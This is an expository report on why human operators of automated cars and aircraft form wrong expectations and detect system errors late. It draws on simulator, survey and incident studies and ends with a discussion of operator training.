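# Wrong expectations of autonomous systems and the late detection of their errors

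## How a wrong expectation delays the detection of an error

Many machines now work on their own while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots supervise machines this way for much of a flight, as do power plant operators and, increasingly, ordinary drivers. The person mostly judges the machine by whether it does what they expect. If that expectation is wrong, they can take longer to notice a real error, and can mistake correct behaviour for a fault.

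Adaptive cruise control is a simple case. It holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the vehicle ahead slows, while the driver steers and keeps watch. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes and the cruise control neither reacts nor alerts the driver. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) calls a failure without any explicit alert to the driver a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) notes that such a failure can begin in sensing the road, choosing what to do or controlling the car. For the first second or so the driver sees nothing unusual, because the vehicle ahead grows larger in the windscreen as it does whenever the cruise control is about to brake.

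The operator, here the driver, is the person responsible for supervising an autonomous system and stepping in when it errs. A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. An expectation mismatch is a difference between what the operator predicts and what the system does. Definitions of automation surprise differ slightly. In Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), the surprise occurs as soon as the system departs from the operator's mental model. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) places it later, when the crew notices the strange behaviour, by which time the consequences may already be serious. Here, the term refers to the moment of noticing, because a wrong expectation lengthens the time between the system's departure from the mental model and the operator noticing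 it.

The delay in detecting an error can be long enough to matter. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US safety database for airline crew reports from 2012 and found 234 in which automation had surprised the pilots. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. When aircraft strayed from their course, air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots in 63% of cases. These reports cannot show how often this happens, because pilots only report what somebody eventually noticed.

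### From the first sign to the corrective action

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) summarises a 1976 analysis in which Curry and Gai split the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. They held that a mental model that does not match reality can cause errors in any of the three. Splitting the response into smaller steps shows more clearly how the time is spent: a sign appears, and the operator looks at it, compares it with a prediction, recognises an error, decides who must act, and acts.

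Some failures give a clear sign and others hardly any. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which Vreuls and colleagues made an autopilot fail during final approach. Pilots without a warning light needed about 7 seconds on average to detect the failure when the autopilot slowly drove the aircraft off its path, and about 16 when it went dead. An expectation can change what the operator takes to be a sign, though not when the first sign appears. A driver who believes that the car announces all its failures will wait for a chime even when the failure is silent.

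An operator who thinks a failure is almost impossible has little reason to check for one often, so a visible sign of one may go unseen for a while.

The comparison with a prediction is the least visible step, and Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, turned it into a formula. They simulated two vehicles on a motorway at 100 km/h, 2.5 seconds apart. The one in front brakes, and the adaptive cruise control of the one behind fails silently. The driver's main cue is looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in the field of view (in the model, its rate of expansion divided by its apparent size). In its simplest form the model reads

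*dA/dt = k × (observed looming − predicted looming)*

where *A* is the evidence that braking is necessary and *k* sets how strongly each bit of unpredicted looming counts. The driver brakes when *A* reaches 1. With ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic, the driver predicts no looming at all, and everything observed counts. With adaptive cruise control the driver predicts the looming that a working system would have allowed while it braked, subtracts it, and accumulates only the rest. Braking therefore starts later. The driver in this model understands a working cruise control perfectly. The only false belief is that the cruise control is working.

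Drivers in the simulator braked later with adaptive cruise control than with ordinary cruise control. Reduced alertness could also explain this delay, because watching a machine is dull and a less alert driver may accumulate evidence more slowly. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues represented this by cutting *k* from 2.7 to 1.1, so that the driver needs about two and a half times as much looming before braking. Both this version of the model and the one that includes the driver's prediction initially predicted longer delays than the drivers showed, and both matched the results well after fitting. The prediction version is somewhat better supported, because it could reproduce the average delays with the parameters fitted for ordinary cruise control. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that the delay exists than that expectation causes all of it.

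People may notice that a system is behaving differently from what they expected without recognising that it has made an error. If a car brakes hard on an empty road, for example, the driver may suppose that its sensors have detected something real and wait to see what it was. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* treats such phantom braking as one of the malfunctions for which data on driver reactions are scarce.

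A driver who has recognised a danger must still decide whether they or the car should deal with it. In partial driving automation (Level 2 on the scale of the engineering society SAE), the system steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise and remains responsible. A driver who expects the car to brake at the last moment may see the danger, understand it and wait. An experiment's instructions can unintentionally remove this decision. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a Level 2 car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. The experimenters had told participants beforehand that the system might falsely detect objects and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely, so participants already knew that dealing with the danger was their job.

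The response to a fault can also be wrong. Some pilots in the 1968 study misidentified the failed control axis, disengaged the wrong one, or switched off the whole autopilot when only part of it had failed. A pilot who disengages the wrong axis must also discover that mistake, and the original fault continues in the meantime.

### Failing to look, and looking with the wrong prediction

A driver who reacts late may have been looking elsewhere, or may have looked straight at the danger and expected the car to handle it. These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, but they call for different remedies. A system that tracks the driver's eyes can help when the driver looks away, but not when the driver sees the danger and expects the car to handle it. Victor and colleagues (2018) describe this wrong expectation in the subtitle of their paper on Volvo's test-track experiments: "Incorrect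 Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel".

Researchers can separate a delay in looking at a hazard from a delay in responding to it if they record eye movements as well as actions. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the time to a driver's first glance at a hazard with the time to the first relevant manoeuvre. The manoeuvre came significantly later with automation on than in manual driving. The glances showed no comparable pattern, apart from one isolated difference that the paper tentatively attributes to chance. Much of the delay therefore seems to have arisen after drivers first looked at the hazard. A wrong expectation would produce that result, but drivers would also have needed time to return their hands to the wheel, and the glance data do not show how much each contributed.

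### What the operator can be wrong about

Operators can be wrong about a system's limits, its current mode, the goal or rule it is following, or who will act.

A driver who thinks adaptive cruise control will stop for anything in the lane is wrong about its limits. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses "expectation mismatch" in roughly this sense, for people who expect too much of a technology's capabilities. This report uses the term more broadly, because an operator can know a system's limits exactly and still wrongly predict what it will do.

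A wrong expectation can come from mode confusion, which means believing that a system is in one operating mode when it is in another that follows different rules. A driver who has switched on ordinary cruise control but believes it is the adaptive kind will wait for braking that is not going to happen, even if they understand both kinds perfectly. Rushby gives the example of an MD-88 crew in a flight simulator whose aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude after the autopilot had changed modes by itself.

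People can easily mistake a mismatch about the goal or rule for a breakdown. In many of Trippe and Mauro's reports, the automation did what the pilots had programmed it to do, but they had made an error while programming it, often in a hurry to follow a new instruction from air traffic control. They therefore believed that the aircraft was heading somewhere else, and looking for a broken component would not have revealed the error.

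The last kind of expectation can be about a machine or a person. A driver may expect the car to brake, and each pilot in a crew of two may expect the other to respond.

Any of these mismatches can make a real error pass as normal behaviour, or make normal behaviour look like an error, which leads to confusion and sometimes to an unnecessary intervention. The second outcome may be common. *Models of Automation Surprise* reports a survey in which 180 airline pilots described their latest automation surprise, and 63% named a system malfunction as a cause. The paper argues that, because aircraft systems are so reliable, most of these answers must reflect poor understanding of equipment that was working. That is plausible, but the survey had no maintenance records to check it against. Trippe and Mauro's reports allow a rough comparison. Among the 213 surprises whose origin they could determine,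 the automation or another technical system had apparently triggered 24%, and pilot errors in operating the automation had played a part in 66%. The samples differ, but the gap between 63% and 24% suggests that pilots blame the machine more often than it is at fault.

### An illustration with cues and odds

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a driver supervises a car that occasionally does something slightly odd, such as braking late or drifting towards the lane marking. Each such cue is three times as likely if the system has failed as if it is working. By Bayes' rule, each cue triples the odds of a failure.

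If each cue triples the odds that the system has failed, a driver who starts at odds of 1 to 999 (one chance in a thousand) reaches 729 to 999 after six cues and needs a seventh to think failure more likely than not. A driver who starts at 1 to 19 (one chance in twenty) needs only three cues, which bring the odds to 27 to 19. If one cue arrives each second and the car is travelling at 70 km/h, it covers about 78 metres in the four extra seconds.

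The starting odds are only half of the calculation. The other half is how strongly the operator thinks a cue points to a failure:

| How much likelier the operator thinks the cue is after a failure | Cues needed from odds of 1 to 999 | Cues needed from odds of 1 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 4 | 2 |
| 3 times | 7 | 3 |
| 1.5 times | 18 | 8 |
| Equally likely | No number is enough | No number is enough |

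A sensible driver would brake well before failure became the more likely explanation, because a crash is far worse than braking needlessly. Both drivers then react sooner, but the difference in the number of cues they need stays the same. If they brake once the chance of failure reaches one in ten, one driver needs five cues and the other needs one. The calculation also treats the cues as independent. Seeing a slow drift a second time adds little evidence, so a real driver might need longer.

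The system's actual failure rate determines which of the two drivers has the wrong expectation. If systems like this one fail one time in twenty on such a road, the first driver trusts the car too much, which delays detection by four seconds. If they fail one time in a thousand, the second driver trusts it too little. After three cues, the true odds of a failure are then only 27 to 999, so 37 of every 38 interventions at that point would be needless. Making operators more suspicious can therefore lead to more needless interventions.

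In the last row of the table, the cue cannot reveal the error at all, which is worse than revealing it slowly. For example, a driver may believe that adaptive cruise control always lets the gap shrink to a few metres before it brakes. The driver would then expect a shrinking gap whether the system was working or had failed, so seeing one, however often, does not change the odds that it has failed. Even an attentive driver could watch until the gap is gone without detecting the failure, unless a different cue reveals it.

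Such an operator may well feel that something is strange. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of surprise measure. The first compares an observation with what the observer expected, and the second compares the observer's beliefs before and after the observation. An observation can score high on the first and zero on the second. An event that would be equally odd from a working system and a failed one startles the operator but doesn't help him or her tell whether the system has failed.

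The idea of adding up unexpected evidence is old in this field. Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, modelled the observer as an estimator that predicts the next reading and a decision rule that adds up the differences between predicted and actual readings. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that apply similar models to people who drive, cross or brake in traffic themselves. In these models, the starting point can represent prior expectation, the rate of accumulation can represent the strength of the evidence, and a separate term covers the time needed to sense and move. The models account for a range of behaviour but do not consistently outperform other kinds of model, and the review leaves out drivers taking over from automation. The models support the general shape of the illustration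 but not its numbers.

The example also shows that training and transparency could change different things. Training can correct the starting odds by teaching operators how often the system fails and under what conditions. It can also correct the weight they give to a cue by teaching them what a working system would do in the same situation. A driver who learns that a working cruise control begins to brake early no longer fits the last row. Transparency means giving the operator information about what the system is doing and why, what it will do next, and its level of confidence. It mainly provides new and stronger cues. A display that shows an empty lane when a lorry is directly ahead gives the driver as much evidence of an error as many late brakings would.

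Training and display design depend on each other to some extent. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, describes knowledge of an automated system as a framework that the pilot must keep filling with current information, so a well-trained pilot with a poor display can still predict wrongly. A good display is also little help to someone who does not know what it should show. When the fault lies in the sensing, a display that only repeats the system's own reading of the road repeats its mistake. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) therefore recommends showing the data that the automation uses next to other data about the world, so that an operator can notice, for example, that mud on a sensor has made the system detect obstacles on a clear road.

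### What experiments measure

Detection time is the time from the first observable sign of a system error to the operator's recognition of it, and response time is the time from that same sign to the operator's corrective action. Researchers cannot observe recognition directly, so they often measure an action and treat it as detection. Mole and colleagues, for example, counted a steering failure as detected when the driver pulled a paddle behind the steering wheel.

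Treating response time as detection time sometimes does little harm, but it misleads when people have a reason to wait. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers facing a head-on collision follow a "stimulus–wait–response" pattern, in which the wait depends on the time remaining, the uncertainty of the situation and the room to manoeuvre. A driver who responds late may therefore have detected the danger early. Slow responses are also ambiguous because, as Bontje and colleagues point out, a lower starting point is indistinguishable from a higher threshold for acting in models with a single possible response. An operator who did not expect a failure can produce the same response times as one who did but wanted to be very sure before intervening.

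A response time alone does not show whether the operator was safe. A driver who takes over after two seconds is in time if the car would leave its lane after ten seconds, but too late if it would leave after one and a half. Mole and colleagues therefore reported how much time was left, when the driver took over, before the car would have crossed the lane edge.

A driver may also take over without having detected an error. In 2.5% of their trials, the driver took control before any failure had begun. On the road, some drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* had accidentally switched the automation off while trying to show the car that their hands were on the wheel. Conversely, pilots in Trippe and Mauro's reports often recovered with the automation still on, so a study that counted only disengagements would have missed these recoveries.

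Missed errors should be counted separately, because an error that nobody finds has no detection time. In the 1968 autopilot study, pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures and 5 of 216 slow drifts, and an average over the detected failures leaves out all 44. Such an average can make a good remedy look bad. Suppose operators find five of ten errors, each after 4 seconds. With a better display, they find the same five just as fast and three more after 12 seconds each. The average detection time rises from 4 seconds to 7, although the operators do strictly better.

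How quickly an operator detects a failure also depends on how often they have already met one. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues note that a participant can be truly surprised only once. The first failure after a period of faultless operation is the closest an experiment comes to the driver who starts at odds of 1 to 999. Mole and colleagues put a steering fault, sometimes a negligible one, into every trial. This suited their measurement of how responses vary with the severity of a failure, but it gave the drivers good reason to expect one.

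Compliance means that the operator follows a system's recommendation, whether or not it is correct. Researchers usually count compliance without timing it. It bears on error detection through automation bias, which *Models of Automation Surprise*, quoting Parasuraman and Manzey, describes as people using a decision aid's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. However, low compliance does not show that operators detect errors well. An operator who rejects one recommendation in three at random will reject about a third of the wrong ones and about a third of the right ones without having detected any errors. To learn whether people can tell an error from correct behaviour, a study has to report compliance separately for right and wrong recommendations.

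## Why operators form wrong expectations

Operators learn what a system does from training, manuals, displays, and use. Car owners also learn from advertising and the news. Any of these sources can leave an operator with a false belief about the system, or with no belief about a situation that later arises. Researchers have studied airline pilots most closely. Pilots are trained professionals who use the same system every working day, so carelessness or inexperience cannot explain most of what they get wrong.

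### What pilots knew about their flight management systems

A flight management system is a computer that can fly an airliner along a route the crew has programmed. In its simpler modes, the pilot dials in a heading or an altitude, and the system reaches and holds it. In its most automated modes, the system follows a series of programmed targets. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well Boeing 737-300 pilots could predict what this system would do.

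Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with this kind of automation. The other six were about to finish training for it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded how each pilot used the system. In quiet phases of the flight, the pilots also answered questions about what the system would do next, or what it would do in situations the experimenters had no time to simulate.

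Routine work gave little trouble. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. They did much worse on less usual situations:

| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| To abort a take-off at 40 knots, the pilot must disconnect the automatic throttle | 4 |
| Which two main mode indications appear during the take-off run | 5 |
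| At what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| How the system controls speed in each of two types of automatic descent | 9 for one type, 8 for the other |

The aborted take-off shows why such gaps matter. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the thrust levers towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back to stop but doesn't disconnect the automatic throttle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection when they described the procedure, although three of them noticed the omission when asked about it. The pilots only described the manoeuvre, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the mistake on a runway.

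The approach mode could cause similar trouble. Seven pilots knew no way to leave it, and another seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not. If air traffic control tells a pilot to turn at once to avoid another aircraft, the pilot has no time to try several methods.

Operators form wrong expectations partly because their instruction is incomplete. In the presentation *What's it doing now?* (2000), Mumaw, a human factors specialist at Boeing, listed gaps in how airlines prepared pilots for automated cockpits. Training covered only the basics and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Pilots learned how to operate a mode, but not why it existed or when to use it. As a result, they had a limited set of procedures and no framework for working out what the system would do in cases the procedures did not cover.

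Some simplification is unavoidable, and Trippe and Mauro argue that pilots do not need to know the underlying engineering. They argue that a pilot needs to know what each mode controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it does when it reaches a target. But Sarter and Woods found that some pilots who could recite a fact about the system did not apply it when the situation called for it, a problem known as inert knowledge.

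Experience flying the aircraft taught pilots some of what they had not known. In one climb mode, the pilot sets a vertical speed, and if the climb is so steep that airspeed falls too far, the system protects the airspeed by switching to another mode. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots could explain this, but none of the six trainees could. However, the groups showed major differences on only three of the tasks. The experienced pilots had apparently learned about situations that came up on ordinary flights, but little about rare ones.

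### Mode changes and weak feedback

A pilot's expectation can be right at first and become wrong when the automation changes mode on its own. Before the simulator experiment, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 and received 135 replies, which included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most involved the same protective change, in which the automation leaves vertical speed mode and the aircraft can then begin to climb or descend at a very different rate without anyone touching the controls.

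Pilots do not always recognise their own part in unexpected changes in the automation. Trippe and Mauro could trace the origin of nine unexpected mode changes in their sample of incident reports. Pilot actions had led to five of them and the automation to three. Pilot actions had also led to all 11 traceable cases in which waypoints or other data disappeared from the flight plan.

One reason operators form wrong expectations is that the effect of an input, or of a missing one, may appear much later. In an incident a pilot described to Sarter and Woods, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude they had entered in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew worked out why, they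 were well past that point. They started the descent, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This rapid descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

Displays often give operators little help in noticing failures. In the simulator experiment, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed during the approach, and its symbols vanished from the main display. The pilots were looking directly at this display, yet some took several minutes to notice. Nobody timed the delays precisely, but they suggest that removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a failure, because nothing new appears to draw the eye.

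In a later experiment, Mumaw used eye tracking to find out where pilots look, working with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens, then at the University of Illinois, and with NASA's Ames research centre. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. According to Mumaw, the team built in a late runway change that deleted the take-off speeds from the computer, and air traffic control instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed path, so that the pilot had to re-engage the navigation modes. The team also falsified the displayed mode three times, twice for the aircraft's pitch and once for the automatic throttle, to see whether the pilot noticed. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental model.

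In the team's study, published in 2007, pilots looked at basic flight parameters far more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the system made by itself. In other cases they looked at a mode indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the study as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. The paper adds that an operator can be aware of information without looking straight at it.

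These lapses come partly from gaps in knowledge, not only from inattention. Mumaw argued before the results were in that monitoring depends on knowledge. A pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to look for the change. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots who get poor feedback about the system have little chance to correct their beliefs through experience. When displays are weak, wrong beliefs and poor monitoring can therefore reinforce each other for years.

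### Long faultless operation and rare conditions

A false belief does no visible harm until a situation exposes it, and some situations rarely arise. After the simulator flight, one pilot told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can also avoid the parts of the system they understand poorly by keeping to a few familiar methods, so they may not discover the gap even over a long career.

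This may make operators overconfident. Sarter and Woods cite an earlier survey by Wiener of pilots who flew another Boeing, the 757. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, only about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The simulator results look much worse, but the comparison is rough because it sets opinions about one aircraft against performance in another, and because the experimenters chose scenarios to find weaknesses. About 55% of the same 757 pilots also agreed that the automation still surprised them, so most of them knew that their understanding was incomplete.

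A long run without failures can lead an operator to expect the same reliability in conditions where the system has not been tested. Suppose a driver has made 300 trips without a failure. If the system failed on one trip in a hundred, a run that long would occur only about 5% of the time, so the driver can reasonably conclude that the failure rate is lower than one in a hundred. But this conclusion only covers similar trips. If all 300 took place on dry motorways, they provide almost no evidence about how the system handles roadworks in the rain.

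Evidence that drivers make this mistake is mostly indirect. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial driving automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after about an hour and a half of instruction. As the weeks went by, the drivers spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more while Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, was on. They may have come to believe that the car would cope, or they may just have learned how long they could look away before it reminded them to hold the wheel, since they responded faster to these reminders over time. The experiment recorded behaviour rather than beliefs, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

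Drivers whose system frequently fails have a different difficulty. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving Beta, a Tesla system that extended partial automation to city streets. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on an interstate in perfect weather. Another was unsure whether there had been a person in the road when the car swerved violently, and checked the camera footage afterwards, which showed nobody there.

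Some of the cars also handed back control for no recognisable reason. One driver described being told to take over immediately on an empty motorway at night. A driver who never learns what caused such a demand cannot predict the next one. Drivers who take over early also do not find out whether the car would have corrected itself, as two of those interviewed thought it might have. Cautious drivers may therefore count many harmless manoeuvres as failures and come to expect too many failures.

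These interviews show how expectations go wrong, but not how often. The interviewees came from online forums for Tesla owners, and 91% were men. The paper's counts, 25 mentions of harsh braking and eight of unexplained disengagement, are keyword matches in transcripts, not numbers of drivers or events. The system has also changed since the interviews.

Software updates are another source of wrong expectations. Some of the Tesla users tried out each new version on the same stretch of road before relying on it. Airline pilots had a similar problem three decades earlier. During Sarter and Woods's survey, three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. The pilots sent in 54 reports of entries that the software rejected, often when the pilots were short of time.

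### Product names, news reports and previous cars

Car owners may form expectations before they first use a system. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests a car that needs no supervision, yet Tesla told drivers by email to keep their hands on the wheel and pay extra attention. According to *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a survey by Teoh compared the names of five partial automation systems then on sale. Respondents were most likely to consider activities such as taking their hands off the wheel safe when the system was called "Autopilot". The survey measured what people believed about a name, whereas an owner who has used the system for a month can also draw on that experience. Biondi, Horrey and Donmez (2023) report in *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* that the American Automobile Association recommended in 2019 that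 manufacturers adopt common names. They also list incorrect mental models and mode confusion among the common problems with Level 2 cars.

Mode confusion is a greater concern when one car offers several levels of automation. At Level 3, unlike at Level 2, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) put 16 drivers in a Volvo that offered both levels. The Level 2 system was real, and a human driver hidden in the back simulated Level 3. All the participants owned cars with adaptive cruise control. They received written information beforehand and detailed instructions in the car, then drove for about 45 minutes on a highway near Gothenburg, using one display on the way out and another on the way back.

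Half of the drivers showed mode confusion, 25 times in all. Some kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road at Level 3, as if they still had to supervise. Others let go of the wheel at Level 2. Only letting go at Level 2 is immediately dangerous, but drivers who supervise a Level 3 car can also misread its requests. Twice, a driver responded to a request to take over by adjusting their grip on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would have returned control to them.

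Another 37 errors came from only five drivers, who did things the situation did not call for, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable. Novakazi and colleagues traced 12 of these errors to expectations from sources such as news reports and magazines, and 12 to experience with previous cars. One participant had read about Level 3 and thought it would work well in the city, despite having been told in the briefing that it was available only on certain highways.

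The researchers had designed one of the two displays to make the driver's responsibilities clearer, but it did not reduce mode confusion. There were 15 cases with that display and 10 with the older one. The researchers concluded that better displays alone will not correct what drivers already believe. The result is suggestive, but with so few drivers the difference could easily be chance, and a different redesign might have worked. The researchers attributed 24 of the 25 cases to misunderstanding the purpose of the system. That category includes failing to distinguish Level 2 from Level 3, so it comes close to restating the confusion rather than explaining it. Many of these drivers may have known which mode was on but misunderstood what it allowed them to do.

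### Wrong expectations on both sides: the Boeing 737 MAX

Designers can also form wrong expectations of operators. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly.

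The manuals pilots used before the first accident did not describe MCAS, so the Lion Air crew could not have predicted what it would do, however well they had studied. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines about the problem in November 2018, before the Ethiopian flight, so missing information cannot fully explain the second accident.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on mistaken assumptions about pilots, which the US National Transportation Safety Board examined in September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement of the stabiliser, counter it at once with the normal controls and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, that fault also made the captain's or first officer's control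 column shake to warn of a stall, and produced alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The crews had to make sense of all this at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require Boeing to reconsider its assessment, taking into account all the alerts that pilots might face at once, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. An assessment that assumes people will respond quickly needs testing under the conditions in which they would have to respond.

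### One person's mistake or a shared one

Researchers disagree about what an automation surprise is. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) distinguishes two views. The individual view treats surprise as a shortcoming in one person's thinking, judged against how they ought to have thought. The other view, which Dekker favours, treats it as part of sensemaking, the continuing effort of people and machines to work out together what is happening.

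Trippe and Mauro clearly state the reasoning behind the individual view, though they do not use it to blame pilots. They argue that a person who is surprised either had a wrong mental model or was working from wrong information. Researchers can test this by asking pilots what a mode will do, comparing their answers with what it does, and checking whether pilots with better answers detect errors sooner.

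Dekker objects that such an analysis stops too early. He discusses an accident to which culture, faulty mental models and old systems contributed. The crew had no appropriate training, written guidance or documentation that could have protected them, and were unlikely to have met the situation in service. Pointing out that they held a false belief would be accurate, but it would not explain why any other crew would probably have held it too. The Lion Air accident supports the same point.

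Some of the pilot research also fits the shared view. Of the 140 surprises in Trippe and Mauro's reports that involved a pilot's error, 73 began when the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Sarter and Woods tested pilots one at a time, but concluded that the problems lay in how designers had combined pilots and automation into a single system. The Volvo experiment is harder to classify because its drivers brought their mistaken beliefs into the car, which favours the individual view, but had picked up many of those beliefs from the press and from other manufacturers' cars.

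The two views disagree mainly about where an explanation should end, and less about what happened. A person's false belief can have causes outside that person's control. A weakness of the shared view is that almost any accident can be described in terms of culture, complexity and collaboration, so it is difficult to say what evidence would count against it. It becomes testable when it leads to a specific prediction, for example that pilots would be surprised less often if controllers changed how they issue late instructions, even if the pilots' knowledge of the automation stayed the same. Trippe and Mauro expect this result, although they start from the individual pilot's mental model.

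## The case for training operators

If operators notice errors late because they have false beliefs about the system, the direct remedy is to correct those beliefs in advance. Supporters of training argue that an operator who knows where a system stops working, and has watched it fail, knows when to look and what to look for. An operator without that knowledge can only wait for something odd to happen, and much of an automated system's normal behavior looks odd to someone who does not understand it.

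Training should also stop operators from interfering with a system that is working. *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation* (Miller, 2022) gives the example of antilock brakes, which surprised some drivers who were unfamiliar with them. These drivers unintentionally defeated the system, causing crashes or making them worse.

Supporters of training can also cite Bainbridge (1983), who observed that when a plant needs manual control, something is probably already wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

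### Four kinds of training

Training can mean at least four things, and each should correct a different belief. For a driver with adaptive cruise control, they might look like this:

| Training | What the driver would learn | Belief it should correct |
|---|---|---|
| Describing functions | The car controls its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver steers and keeps watch | What the system does in each mode, and who has to act |
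| Listing limits | The conditions in which the car may fail to detect a vehicle | Where failures are likely |
| Explaining how the system senses and decides | How the car measures the gap, and when it starts to brake | What a working system would do next, even in a situation on no list |
| Practising failures | What it is like when the car does not brake, in a simulator or on a closed track | That a failure will not happen, or will announce itself |

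In the earlier illustration, a list of limits would mainly change the driver's starting odds, an explanation would mainly change how much a cue counts, and practice can change both.

No list of a system's limits can be complete, but a driver who knows that a sensor measures the gap to the car ahead can work out that mud might block the sensor, even if the manual doesn't say so. Trippe and Mauro's advice to teach pilots where each mode gets its data relies on the same reasoning. But people don't always use such knowledge when they need it, as some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator showed. Experiments have tested lists of limits and practice with failures more directly than they have tested explanations of how a system works, so the case for explanations rests more on argument.

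### What drivers remember of a description

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) tested how much the first description of a system matters. The dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes the experiment. Fifty-one drivers drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks, all with the same adaptive cruise control. Seventeen had received a correct description of it, 17 an idealised description that left out its problems, and 17 a description that included problems that never occurred.

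With use, the beliefs of both groups given bad descriptions converged on those of the correctly informed group. But drivers who had received the idealised description trusted and accepted the system less with each drive, and neither measure recovered. In the correctly informed group, trust and acceptance grew steadily, although these drivers met the same problems. Both also grew, from a lower start, among the drivers who had been warned of too many problems. A manufacturer that hides a system's limits to avoid putting customers off may therefore lose their trust later.

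The drivers also had a visual task to do while driving. How often they completed it served as a measure of awareness, on the assumption that a driver who expects trouble will put the task aside. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after they had met the problem once. This is good evidence that a description can help operators know when to look, but it does not show that they would recognise a failure sooner. Test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues also challenge the assumption that drivers who know the system's limits will act in time.

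Limits that drivers had been told about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. In the simulator, drivers given the incorrect description were less prepared by the second drive for the problems it mentioned. Those problems did not exist, so forgetting them made the drivers' beliefs more accurate.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues studied fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours of driving. Limits described in the manual tended to drop out of the drivers' mental models if they never came up on the route.

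Forgetting these limits did little harm on that route, but a driver who has forgotten a limit cannot allow for it on other roads. The dissertation recommends concentrating instruction on the first few hours of use and then reminding drivers of the limits from time to time, for example on the car's display.

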